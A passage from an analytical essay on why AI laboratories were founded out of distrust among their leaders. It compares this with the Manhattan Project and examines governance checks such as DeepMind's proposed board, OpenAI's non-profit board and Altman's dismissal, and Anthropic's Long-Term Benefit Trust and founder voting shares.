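Amodei's stated reason was mainly distrust of OpenAI's leaders, whereas OpenAI's founders had feared what a rival company would do with AGI. Anthropic's founders had worked for the people they distrusted and knew them well, so their judgment is better informed but also harder to separate from office politics.

Some evidence suggests a struggle over control. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever answered questions about a memo in which he had criticised Altman's leadership. One of his complaints was that when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, in an earlier dispute, Altman neither accepted nor rejected those conditions. If this account is accurate, Amodei tried to gain authority inside OpenAI before he left to have it elsewhere. Sutskever was not a neutral witness, because he shared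 the leadership of research with Amodei and would have lost his own position.

The demand could have come from safety concern or from rivalry, since a person might want Brockman gone because he seemed reckless or because he was hard to work with. Money is a less likely motive. The founders gave up senior jobs at one of the best-known laboratories for a company without a product, almost two years before ChatGPT showed how much people would pay for such models. They have since become extremely rich, but few people in 2021 would have expected that.

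OpenAI and Anthropic briefly considered reuniting in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors removed Altman. The proposed merger would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies. Sutskever testified that he strongly opposed it and that it failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. A few days of crisis are a poor test of whether people worried about AI can share control, but the merger was a real chance to replace two competing laboratories with one.

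### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its models to lie for the sake of political correctness, and that Page had not taken AI safety seriously. He wanted to offer a third option. He argued that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy people, because people are an interesting part of it.

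This is a weak argument for safety, because scientists often dissect things they find interesting. But Musk was fairly clearly expressing distrust. He objected to the values that others would give their models, much as he had objected to Page's values in 2015.

Musk's later conduct fits a wish for control better than a wish to spread it. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public good as well as profit. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. *Book review* finds it strange to read of his fear of a big corporation controlling AI now that he has merged his AI company into a conglomerate worth over a trillion dollars, and suggests that some of his concern may have been specific to Google. If Musk thinks Page and Altman are dangerous and he isn't, he could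 sincerely oppose their control of AI while welcoming his own.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing until it had built one. Sutskever told Bloomberg that this would keep the company out of a "competitive rat race". His stated reason concerned commercial pressure more than any person, though he had voted to remove Altman seven months before founding the company.

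In 2023 Sutskever told his team at OpenAI, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", as Fortune (2025) reported from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. He expected others to fight over the technology and thought the scientists would need protection. That belief is a reason to work in secret with few colleagues, as Safe Superintelligence does. In July 2025 Gross left, and Sutskever became chief executive and wrote that the company was flattered by interest from possible buyers but wanted to see its work through. He was protecting either the mission or his independence, and there are no private company papers to help determine which.

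Jan Leike led a safety team at OpenAI with Sutskever and resigned in the same week, writing that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He had much the same fear as Sutskever and at least as strong a complaint about OpenAI's leaders, but he took a job at Anthropic instead of founding a laboratory. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI out of the same fear and went on to write and forecast. Fear and distrust can make people leave a laboratory without making them want one of their own. The people who founded laboratories also needed investors, a reputation that would attract staff, and a belief that they should be in charge.

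### More laboratories, each with its own leaders

Distrust increased the number of frontier laboratories. Two of the four main American ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, began because people worried about AI's risks didn't trust whoever was ahead at the time. If Musk and Altman had trusted Hassabis and Page, much of the talent and money might have gone to Google, and control of the technology might now be more concentrated across the industry.

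Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race would have happened anyway, though his reviewer isn't convinced. The recent wave of scientists leaving the big laboratories to start companies gives Mallaby some support. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's most famous work, now has his own company with backing from the investment firm Sequoia. Investors will pay handsomely for the talent of founders like these, which is enough to explain their companies without a fear of dictatorship. That explanation works much less well for OpenAI in 2015 or Anthropic in early 2021, when nobody could be sure that models like theirs would ever make money, so if distrust mattered, it mattered most in those early years.

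The new laboratories spread control less than their number suggests, because each needed far more computing power than its founders could buy. OpenAI got it from Microsoft, and Anthropic got it from Amazon and from Google, whose power had alarmed OpenAI's founders.

Some of the founders sought control for themselves, while others accepted limits on it. Musk asked for control of DeepMind, then of OpenAI, then of OpenAI again through Tesla, and finally got it at xAI. Altman wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive and got the job. Hassabis gave up ownership of DeepMind to get access to Google's computers, and Sutskever and Brockman offered in 2017 to let others fire them. Amodei shares control of Anthropic with his co-founders and a trust. None of the founders who broke away ended up working under the people they distrusted.

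Their distrust also made the laboratories hurry. According to *Book review*, Mallaby found that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had built one but was holding it back. If Mallaby is right, Anthropic's caution didn't slow the race, because OpenAI reacted to what it thought Anthropic would do. DeepMind's leaders had not worried much about either company before ChatGPT's release. Five months after it, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", although he had once hoped that a single team would build AGI.

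## What the atomic bomb project shows about fear of a rival

Hassabis liked the Manhattan Project as a model for his secluded team of AGI researchers. The physicists who first called for an atomic bomb had much the same fear as the founders who later competed with him, that somebody worse might build the technology first. Because the Manhattan Project is over, we can see who controlled the bomb once it existed, and whether that changed when the original reason for building it disappeared.

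### Why physicists asked for a bomb

By 1939 physicists in several countries suspected that splitting one uranium atom could set off the splitting of others, releasing enormous energy in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, wrote most of a letter about this for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt. Einstein (1939), in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt*, warned that a bomb was conceivable and mentioned two hints of German interest. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

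Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, had even less to go on. In March 1940 they calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. This was far too low, but it made a bomb look practical. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, told the British government that they had no information that anyone else had thought of it. They still wanted production to start as soon as possible, for these reasons:

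1. The theory was already in print, so Germany might well be working on a bomb.
2. A plant for separating uranium-235 could be small enough to escape notice.
3. No shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another.
4. Separation would take months at best, so it would be too late to start once Germany had a bomb.

Someone who accepted this argument would want a bomb programme even if she thought the chance of a German bomb was 5%. Hardly anything could change her mind, because failing to find German plants would be weak evidence that there were none.

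Frisch and Peierls doubted that Britain could ever use the weapon, since it would kill so many civilians. In a 1985 essay quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the British work, recalled persuading himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. But none of these physicists would decide how the Allies used the bomb.

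### How the Army took control

Einstein and Szilard's 1939 letter suggested that Roosevelt choose a trusted go-between to keep government departments informed and raise money from private donors. Neither man asked to run a bomb programme. In April 1940 Einstein took an interest in a plan for a non-profit organisation with its own trustees, which could take private and public money. OpenAI's founders chose a similar structure in 2015.

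The bomb project soon needed far more money than a charity could have raised. The United States built industrial towns to enrich uranium and make plutonium for bombs, and had spent about $2 billion by the end of the war. The Army, whose engineers were used to building on that scale, took over the project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge.

The physicists had also asked for secrecy, which officials later used against them. Frisch and Peierls wanted their memorandum kept from German scientists, and Einstein raised the question of holding back a paper by Szilard on chain reactions. British officials then kept Frisch and Peierls off the committee that studied their idea, because they were technically enemy aliens. In America, Groves divided the work so that most people knew only their own part. He also tried to have Szilard interned, but the Secretary of War refused.

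In 1939, a letter from Szilard and Einstein was enough to start the government's work on uranium. By March 1945 Szilard wanted to speak to Roosevelt about policy for the bomb, and he asked Einstein for another letter. Secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling Einstein what he wanted to say to the president. Einstein recommended him anyway, explaining that Szilard was worried about the lack of contact between the scientists and the Cabinet members who made policy. Roosevelt died on 12 April, before the letter reached him.

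### What happened when the German threat disappeared

German officials decided against a full-scale bomb effort in 1942, and from then on the Allies were racing a rival that had largely dropped out. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found Weizsäcker's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In the race model, a team becomes less careful when it knows a rival is close behind. The Allied physicists, by contrast, hurried because they knew so little about their rival and had good reason to assume the worst.

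Rotblat, by then at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, asked to leave. He says in *Rotblat Account* that he had already been shocked in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was recalling this four decades later and admits that he may not have the exact words. But Groves told a government hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge, so Rotblat probably understood him correctly.

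When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of being a spy. Rotblat showed that its main claims were false, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

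Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany. The reason they most often gave him for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists on the project had no moral qualms. His account is a personal impression, but it suggests that people can join a dangerous project out of fear and stay for other reasons.

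### Why the scientists' protests failed

On 1 June 1945 a committee advising the new president, Harry Truman, recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory learned of this and formed their own committee under James Franck, with Szilard as a member. They sent their report to Washington ten days after the recommendation.

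*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) described fear of a German bomb as American scientists' "main motivation" for starting the work. It argued that secrecy would protect the American monopoly for only a few years, and that other countries might overcome the head start in three or four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

Their main objection to a surprise attack was that it would destroy trust. Other countries would hardly believe that the United States wanted to abolish by treaty a weapon it had secretly built and suddenly used. They preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. But even the dissenters saw some value in staying ahead. They argued that readers who thought a treaty was hopeless should want the United States to keep the bomb secret for longer, to increase its lead.

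Franck and his colleagues wrote that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". An Army censor changed this to "considerations, merely, of military tactics". The censor also inked out the sentence after their explanation that they had built the bomb out of fear of Germany. Four senior scientists on an official panel, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Because the scientists disagreed, officials could follow the advice that suited them.

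In July 1945, Szilard tried to get a petition to President Truman that he and 69 others had signed. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) wrote that the danger of a German atomic attack had passed. He asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them.

Mitchell writes in *The First Nuclear Protest* that Groves was already looking for ways to counter Szilard, and that the FBI was following Szilard. The petition went up through the Army, and neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, according to the museum's introduction to Szilard (1945), *Szilard Petition*. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed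 the petition, thinks officials probably used these lists to punish the signatories.

Truman might well have used the bomb even if he had read Szilard's petition. His advisers had made up their minds, the war with Japan was still going on, and Szilard himself conceded that atomic attacks might be effective. But the signatories, whose work had by their own account placed the bomb "in the hands of the Army", couldn't even put their case to the person who would decide whether to use it.

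### The plan for international control

After the war, many of the scientists campaigned for international control of atomic energy. Oppenheimer helped write the most ambitious official proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the two men who oversaw it. He and his colleagues first considered letting every country run its own atomic plants under international inspection, but decided that inspection alone would fail.

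Much of the work needed for a power plant is also needed for a bomb. Inspectors would have to know as much as the people trying to deceive them, and few talented scientists would want such a dreary job. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from national governments. Every bomb required uranium, so an international authority could control the mines and run the plants that made bomb material. Inspection would then be much easier, because any such plant in other hands would be a clear warning. In Bostrom's broad sense, the authority would have been a singleton for one technology. The report responded to fear of rivals by recommending more concentrated control, but in a body that belonged to everyone.

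Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the United States would have had to share its atomic secrets in stages. The officials who forwarded the report estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. In a passage reproduced by Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* answered such worries by arguing that the American monopoly would end anyway and that the plan would only end it sooner.

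The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he proposed guaranteed punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the controls were working.

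Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones.

Each side proposed a plan under which the other would take the first big risk. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union open its mines and industry to outsiders while the United States still had the only bombs. If the Americans had then backed out, the Soviets would have given up secrecy and time for nothing. Gromyko's plan would have had the United States destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building their own. According to OSTI's *International Control*, American leaders also saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet troops who remained in eastern Europe while American soldiers were being sent home.

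The United States and the Soviet Union did move closer on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files showing that in November he approved a call for permanent international inspection. But his foreign minister had just condemned Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. On 31 December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union had a veto there.

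Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. He added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his bombs either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the plan for international control "overdetermined", meaning it had several sufficient causes. They think the American government had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946. If so, the plan would probably have failed even without its clause on vetoes. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the clause "unrealistic".

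The scientists had more success at home. They lobbied against leaving atomic energy to the military, and in 1946 Congress gave it to a civilian commission. But control stayed with the American government, and the same law cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain, where Frisch and Peierls had written their memorandum.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that fear of a worse actor can concentrate control, and that the people who raise the alarm may not keep it. Without that fear, the United States might still have built a bomb eventually, but it is hard to see why it would have started such an expensive and uncertain project in the middle of a war. The physicists had influence in 1939 because hardly anyone else understood the danger. By 1945 the government had the factories, the bombs and the power to keep the physicists quiet.

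Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is only one case, and that a single large shock might have changed its outcome. They also note that governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies are developing most AI. Szilard needed money from the state, but Altman, Musk and Amodei could raise it from investors, so they have kept much more control over what they started. A government could still take that control from them.

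Commercial demand makes AI harder to put under international control than uranium would have been in 1946. Few businesses needed uranium then, so an authority could have taken over the supply without disrupting much else. Companies all over the world now use AI and the chips it runs on. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly on superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for the inspection agency that Altman described, has worked in this limited way since 1957. It has not stopped every country that wanted a bomb, but only nine countries have one today, so Oppenheimer and his co-authors may have been too pessimistic about inspection.

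Competition among many developers also makes it harder to tell when the reason for racing is gone. The Manhattan Project's scientists had one main rival, and by the end of 1944 they could learn that it had failed. If one AI laboratory gave up, the others would still fear each other and developers in China. Their leaders may never face the choice Rotblat faced, and they have customers and investors who want them to continue.

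## Whether safety-minded founders accept limits on their own power

Szilard and his colleagues had no way to bind the people who took over the bomb. The founders of AI laboratories, by contrast, could write their companies' rules while the companies were still small, and several made themselves easier to overrule. Hassabis and his co-founders made a safety board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. Altman worked for a non-profit board that could dismiss him, and he took no shares of his own in OpenAI. Amodei and his co-founders promised that outsiders with no money in Anthropic would choose most of its board.

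The best evidence for the view that fear of catastrophe spreads control among more people is that the most worried founders set up bodies that could dismiss them. If fear simply made people seek power, these founders should have protected their own control, as Zuckerberg, Page and Brin did by writing their companies' rules so that shareholders couldn't overrule them.

However, a board or trust that serves a mission also takes some power away from shareholders. In an ordinary company, they elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive answers to the mission body instead if it is strong and independent, but if it is weak or friendly, he may answer to nobody. A founder could therefore propose much the same structure whether he wanted limits on his own power or freedom from his investors. Whether he accepts a limit when it requires a large sacrifice should show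 which he wanted.

| Laboratory | Who could overrule the leader | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as its founders proposed | A board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent | The interest of the world as well as of the business |
| OpenAI, until 2025 | The directors of a non-profit | A duty to humanity that came before any duty to investors |
| Anthropic | Directors, most of them chosen by a trust | A duty to balance profit against the public benefit |

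### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google had agreed to a safety board, but it met only once, and DeepMind's founders wanted something stronger. In 2015 Google reorganised into separate businesses under a new parent company, Alphabet. This gave the founders an opportunity, and they spent much of the next six years trying to turn DeepMind into what they called a "global interest company".

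Mallaby describes a plan for a board of nine, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members. To outvote the other, each company would have needed two of the three independents, so a great deal depended on who chose them. If the independents were equally likely to side with either company, DeepMind would have won half of its disputes with Alphabet. If one of them reliably sided with DeepMind, DeepMind would have needed only one of the other two and would have won three-quarters.

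The founders also planned to raise $5 billion in independent funding, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, so $5 billion would have covered about eight years of losses at that rate. But its costs were growing, and nearly all of its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which might have bought less if DeepMind had left Alphabet.

Google refused to give up control of DeepMind. It had bought the company, covered its losses and written off £1.1 billion of its debt, and Google's main products had come to depend on AI. It had little reason to accept a third of the votes in a company it already owned. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had told its staff in April that the talks were over. According to the newspaper, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

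DeepMind's founders were trying both to share control and to gain it. If they had wanted only to restrain DeepMind, they could have asked for an outside board with a veto and left Google as the owner. Their plan would also have reduced Google from full control to a minority of seats and given the founders three guaranteed votes, up from none. But they kept proposing a board on which outsiders would hold six of the nine seats, even though with Hoffman's money they might have resigned and started a company they controlled outright, as Musk later did with xAI. Resigning would have meant leaving behind Google's computers and the research Google owned, so their choice wasn't purely a sacrifice. They seem to have wanted independence from Google badly enough to accept real limits in exchange.

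Hassabis has since gained more influence inside Google than he would probably have had outside it. He has led its combined AI groups since 2023, although Google's chief executive can still replace him. In February 2025 Google dropped a public promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis had opposed military uses of DeepMind's technology when he sold the company, but he co-wrote the post announcing the change. He argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that shared their values should work together. He may have had good reasons to change his mind as the world changed, but an independent board could have asked him to defend the decision before Google made it.

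### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI put two kinds of limit on itself. One was a promise in its 2018 charter to help a careful, like-minded rival that came close to AGI first. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but would typically act if the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that shares its values and is close to AGI is remarkable for a company, and it directly addresses the worry that safety-minded people race each other for no good reason. It is also almost impossible to enforce, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met those conditions. OpenAI has never invoked the clause. It kept competing when Anthropic's models led a widely cited index in November 2026, which didn't break the promise, since leading an index is different from being two years from AGI.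 But a company that never declares a rival both close and trustworthy can compete until the end without breaking its word.

The other limit was the non-profit board, which had the ordinary legal power to hire and dismiss the chief executive. Most directors had to have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI warned investors in its for-profit arm that its duty to its mission came before their returns, and advised them to think of their investment as something like a donation.

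### The dismissal and return of Altman

At the start of 2023 OpenAI's non-profit had nine directors. Hoffman, Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left during the year, and the others couldn't agree on replacements. The remaining insiders were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University. When Sutskever sided with the outsiders, they had four of the six votes.

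On 17 November 2023 the four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

In a podcast interview the following year, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He later testified that much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that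 he hadn't checked it with the other people involved.

Altman's side thought an inexperienced board had acted hastily on one-sided evidence. He admitted that he should have shown "more grace and care" in his dispute with a director he believed was harming the company. OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 they reported its conclusion that the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

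The two accounts disagree less than they appear to. Toner complained that directors can't supervise safety if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them, a problem that can exist without any single unsafe product. The episode therefore tested whether the board could remove a leader it distrusted, not whether it could stop a dangerous model.

The board kept Altman out for five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, offered jobs to him, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. About 740 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. According to the New York Times, Toner told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. She may have been right under the charter, but almost nobody who worked there agreed.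 Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Employees had several reasons to side with Altman. Many admired him, and the board had given them no evidence against him. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. We can't tell how much each motive mattered from a letter that people signed over a weekend. The board might have won if it had prepared its case and explained it to the staff. Toner said that the directors kept quiet because they feared Altman would undermine them if he learned of their plans, which shows how weak they thought their position was.

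The directors, who held no shares, had used their power as the founders intended when they judged Altman unfit for the mission and removed him without asking investors. But their legal authority covered only OpenAI itself. The researchers could leave, and Microsoft owned the computers that ran OpenAI's models, so Altman could get his job back without holding a vote or any shares.

### What the restructuring changed

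After Sam Altman's return, investors wanted OpenAI to have a more conventional corporate structure. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. A later $40 billion round, led by the Japanese group SoftBank, could have shrunk to $20 billion. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control of the business in return for shares.

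Former employees, charities and Musk objected to OpenAI's plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene because they have a legal duty to protect charitable assets, and OpenAI needed them not to oppose the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Its safety committee, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the mission,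 not shareholders' financial interests.

The corporation's directors can dismiss Altman, and the Foundation can replace them if they won't. However, the Foundation can hardly act as an independent check while the two boards have almost all the same members, as they did when the new structure began. Altman sat on both boards, and Kolter was the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the corporation's. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general to have at least two such directors within a year.

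Fortune (2026) described a Harvard Law School paper that compares OpenAI's structure with Anthropic's. One expert quoted in the article worried about what would happen when OpenAI tried to sell shares to the public. If investors disliked the structure, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he said. The agreement doesn't prevent such a request, but OpenAI would at least have to persuade a public official.

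### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders planned early on to limit their own control. The company wrote an early version of the limit into its first investment documents in 2021 and announced the finished Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic argued that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company but the general public can't, even though AI might do the public enormous harm or good. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors tend to put shareholders first. Anthropic therefore wanted "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes and no financial interest.

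The Trust has seats for five trustees, who hold the special share that lets them choose most of Anthropic's directors. The company must also notify them before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares.

The trustees can't give Amodei orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's stock-market filing explicitly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release they thought reckless, they would have to persuade or replace their directors, who would then have to outvote the others. That might take days or weeks, so it would work better against a leader who had been careless for a year than against a single bad decision.

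Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had worked on the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, presented it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as an innovative answer to the question of whether corporate governance can make AI safer. Anthropic was more cautious, calling the Trust an experiment that it wasn't yet ready to recommend to others.

Anthropic's board chose the original trustees after a year of interviews. Under the rules Anthropic has described, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the founders no longer appoint them. In October 2026, loops pointed out that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement might require the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. loops thought Anthropic should publish both, since its stated purpose is to benefit humanity and the public has an interest in who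 governs it.

### How the trustees have used their power

The Trust has filled its board seats slowly, with people from business and government. It chose Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Chris Liddell, an official in the first Trump White House, joined in February 2026. In April the Trust added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. That was about a year before the deadline Anthropic had set in 2023.

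The Trust's majority on the board lasted roughly a month. Kreps resigned in May, and by 7 October, according to loops, the trustees had not replaced him. This left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. As chief executive, Dario Amodei can break a tie, though presumably not in a vote on his own dismissal, because of the conflict of interest. A tied vote would leave him in his job anyway.

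The trustees could have ended this situation at any time by filling one seat. They may have been looking for a good candidate, and five months isn't long to find a director for one of the world's most valuable companies. Still, they left themselves without a majority while Anthropic prepared its listing and its founders asked for new voting rights. They would probably have hurried if they had expected a confrontation.

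The Trust's membership has changed almost completely. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. By October 2026, only the chairman, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads a health charity, remained from that group. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background in law and international affairs Anthropic had called invaluable, had joined and left by then.

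Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The new trustees would have to rely on others to judge whether a model was dangerous, and Anthropic's own staff know the most about its models. But people with long careers elsewhere don't need the approval of AI researchers or a future job at a laboratory. Bernanke, for example, ran the Federal Reserve, whose role is partly to refuse what politicians want. Expertise and independence would both help trustees confront a chief executive, but few people have much of both.

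There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or blocking anything Amodei wanted to do. He may never have tried to do anything the trustees opposed, or he may consult them first. The trustees may also see their job as choosing respectable directors and leaving the rest to management. The company's public statements don't make clear which of these explanations is correct.

### Who could undo the Trust

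Anthropic wanted a structure that would be hard for anyone to evade during a crisis, but it also expected to get some things wrong. In 2023 it included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which allowed a sufficiently large majority of shareholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. The Harvard paper described by Fortune treats investors' ability to end the Trust as the key difference from OpenAI, but considers Anthropic's model the better one.

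One argument for such a provision is that investors who have a formal way to overrule a board have less reason to use threats. OpenAI's investors had no lawful way to overrule its board in 2023, so they helped Altman and the staff threaten a mass departure. But with such a provision, a large enough majority of the people the Trust was supposed to restrain could abolish it whenever they found its limits too burdensome.

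The company's charter before the listing contained no such override, according to loops, who inferred that the power must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The charter required the Trust's consent to convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one. Mowshowitz reads the stock-market filing as now allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Anthropic created a special class of shares for non-founder employees, with votes on a few matters and no right to profits. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to undo the Trust has moved from the investors towards the people who run the company and their employees.

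The founders also gained voting power in 2026. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its leaders extra votes for the first time, to protect them from outside shareholders. The company then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The result was the single share, described earlier, that carries 50.1% of general votes.

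Each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares at the time of the filing. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together owned about a tenth of the company. Those shares and the special share together let them cast at least 55% of general votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave the seven with about 2% of Anthropic and still a majority of general votes.

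Before the listing, preferred shareholders, whose shares carried special rights, elected one of the seven directors on their own. Now the founders' share normally decides every seat that the Trust doesn't. Popular AI points out that the Trust and the founders can together elect the entire board.

The founders accepted some limits on the special share. None of them can use it alone, because each of the seven has one vote on how to cast it and a majority must agree. Zuckerberg, by contrast, doesn't need colleagues to agree on how he votes. If the founders can't agree, the share follows the votes of the ordinary shareholders. It begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days, and the company buys it back for nothing after another 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. But if only three founders were left, two of them could usually direct a majority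 of the company's votes.

The listing also made the company's committees less independent than they might have been. Because the Trust controls most board seats, the stock exchange exempts Anthropic from some of its usual requirements. Anthropic has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's *The Standard*. The Trust was meant to check the founders, but its control of the board allowed one of them to take a seat she couldn't normally have held. The safety and risk committee's two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, both came to the board through the Trust, according to the same report.

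### The promise to pause

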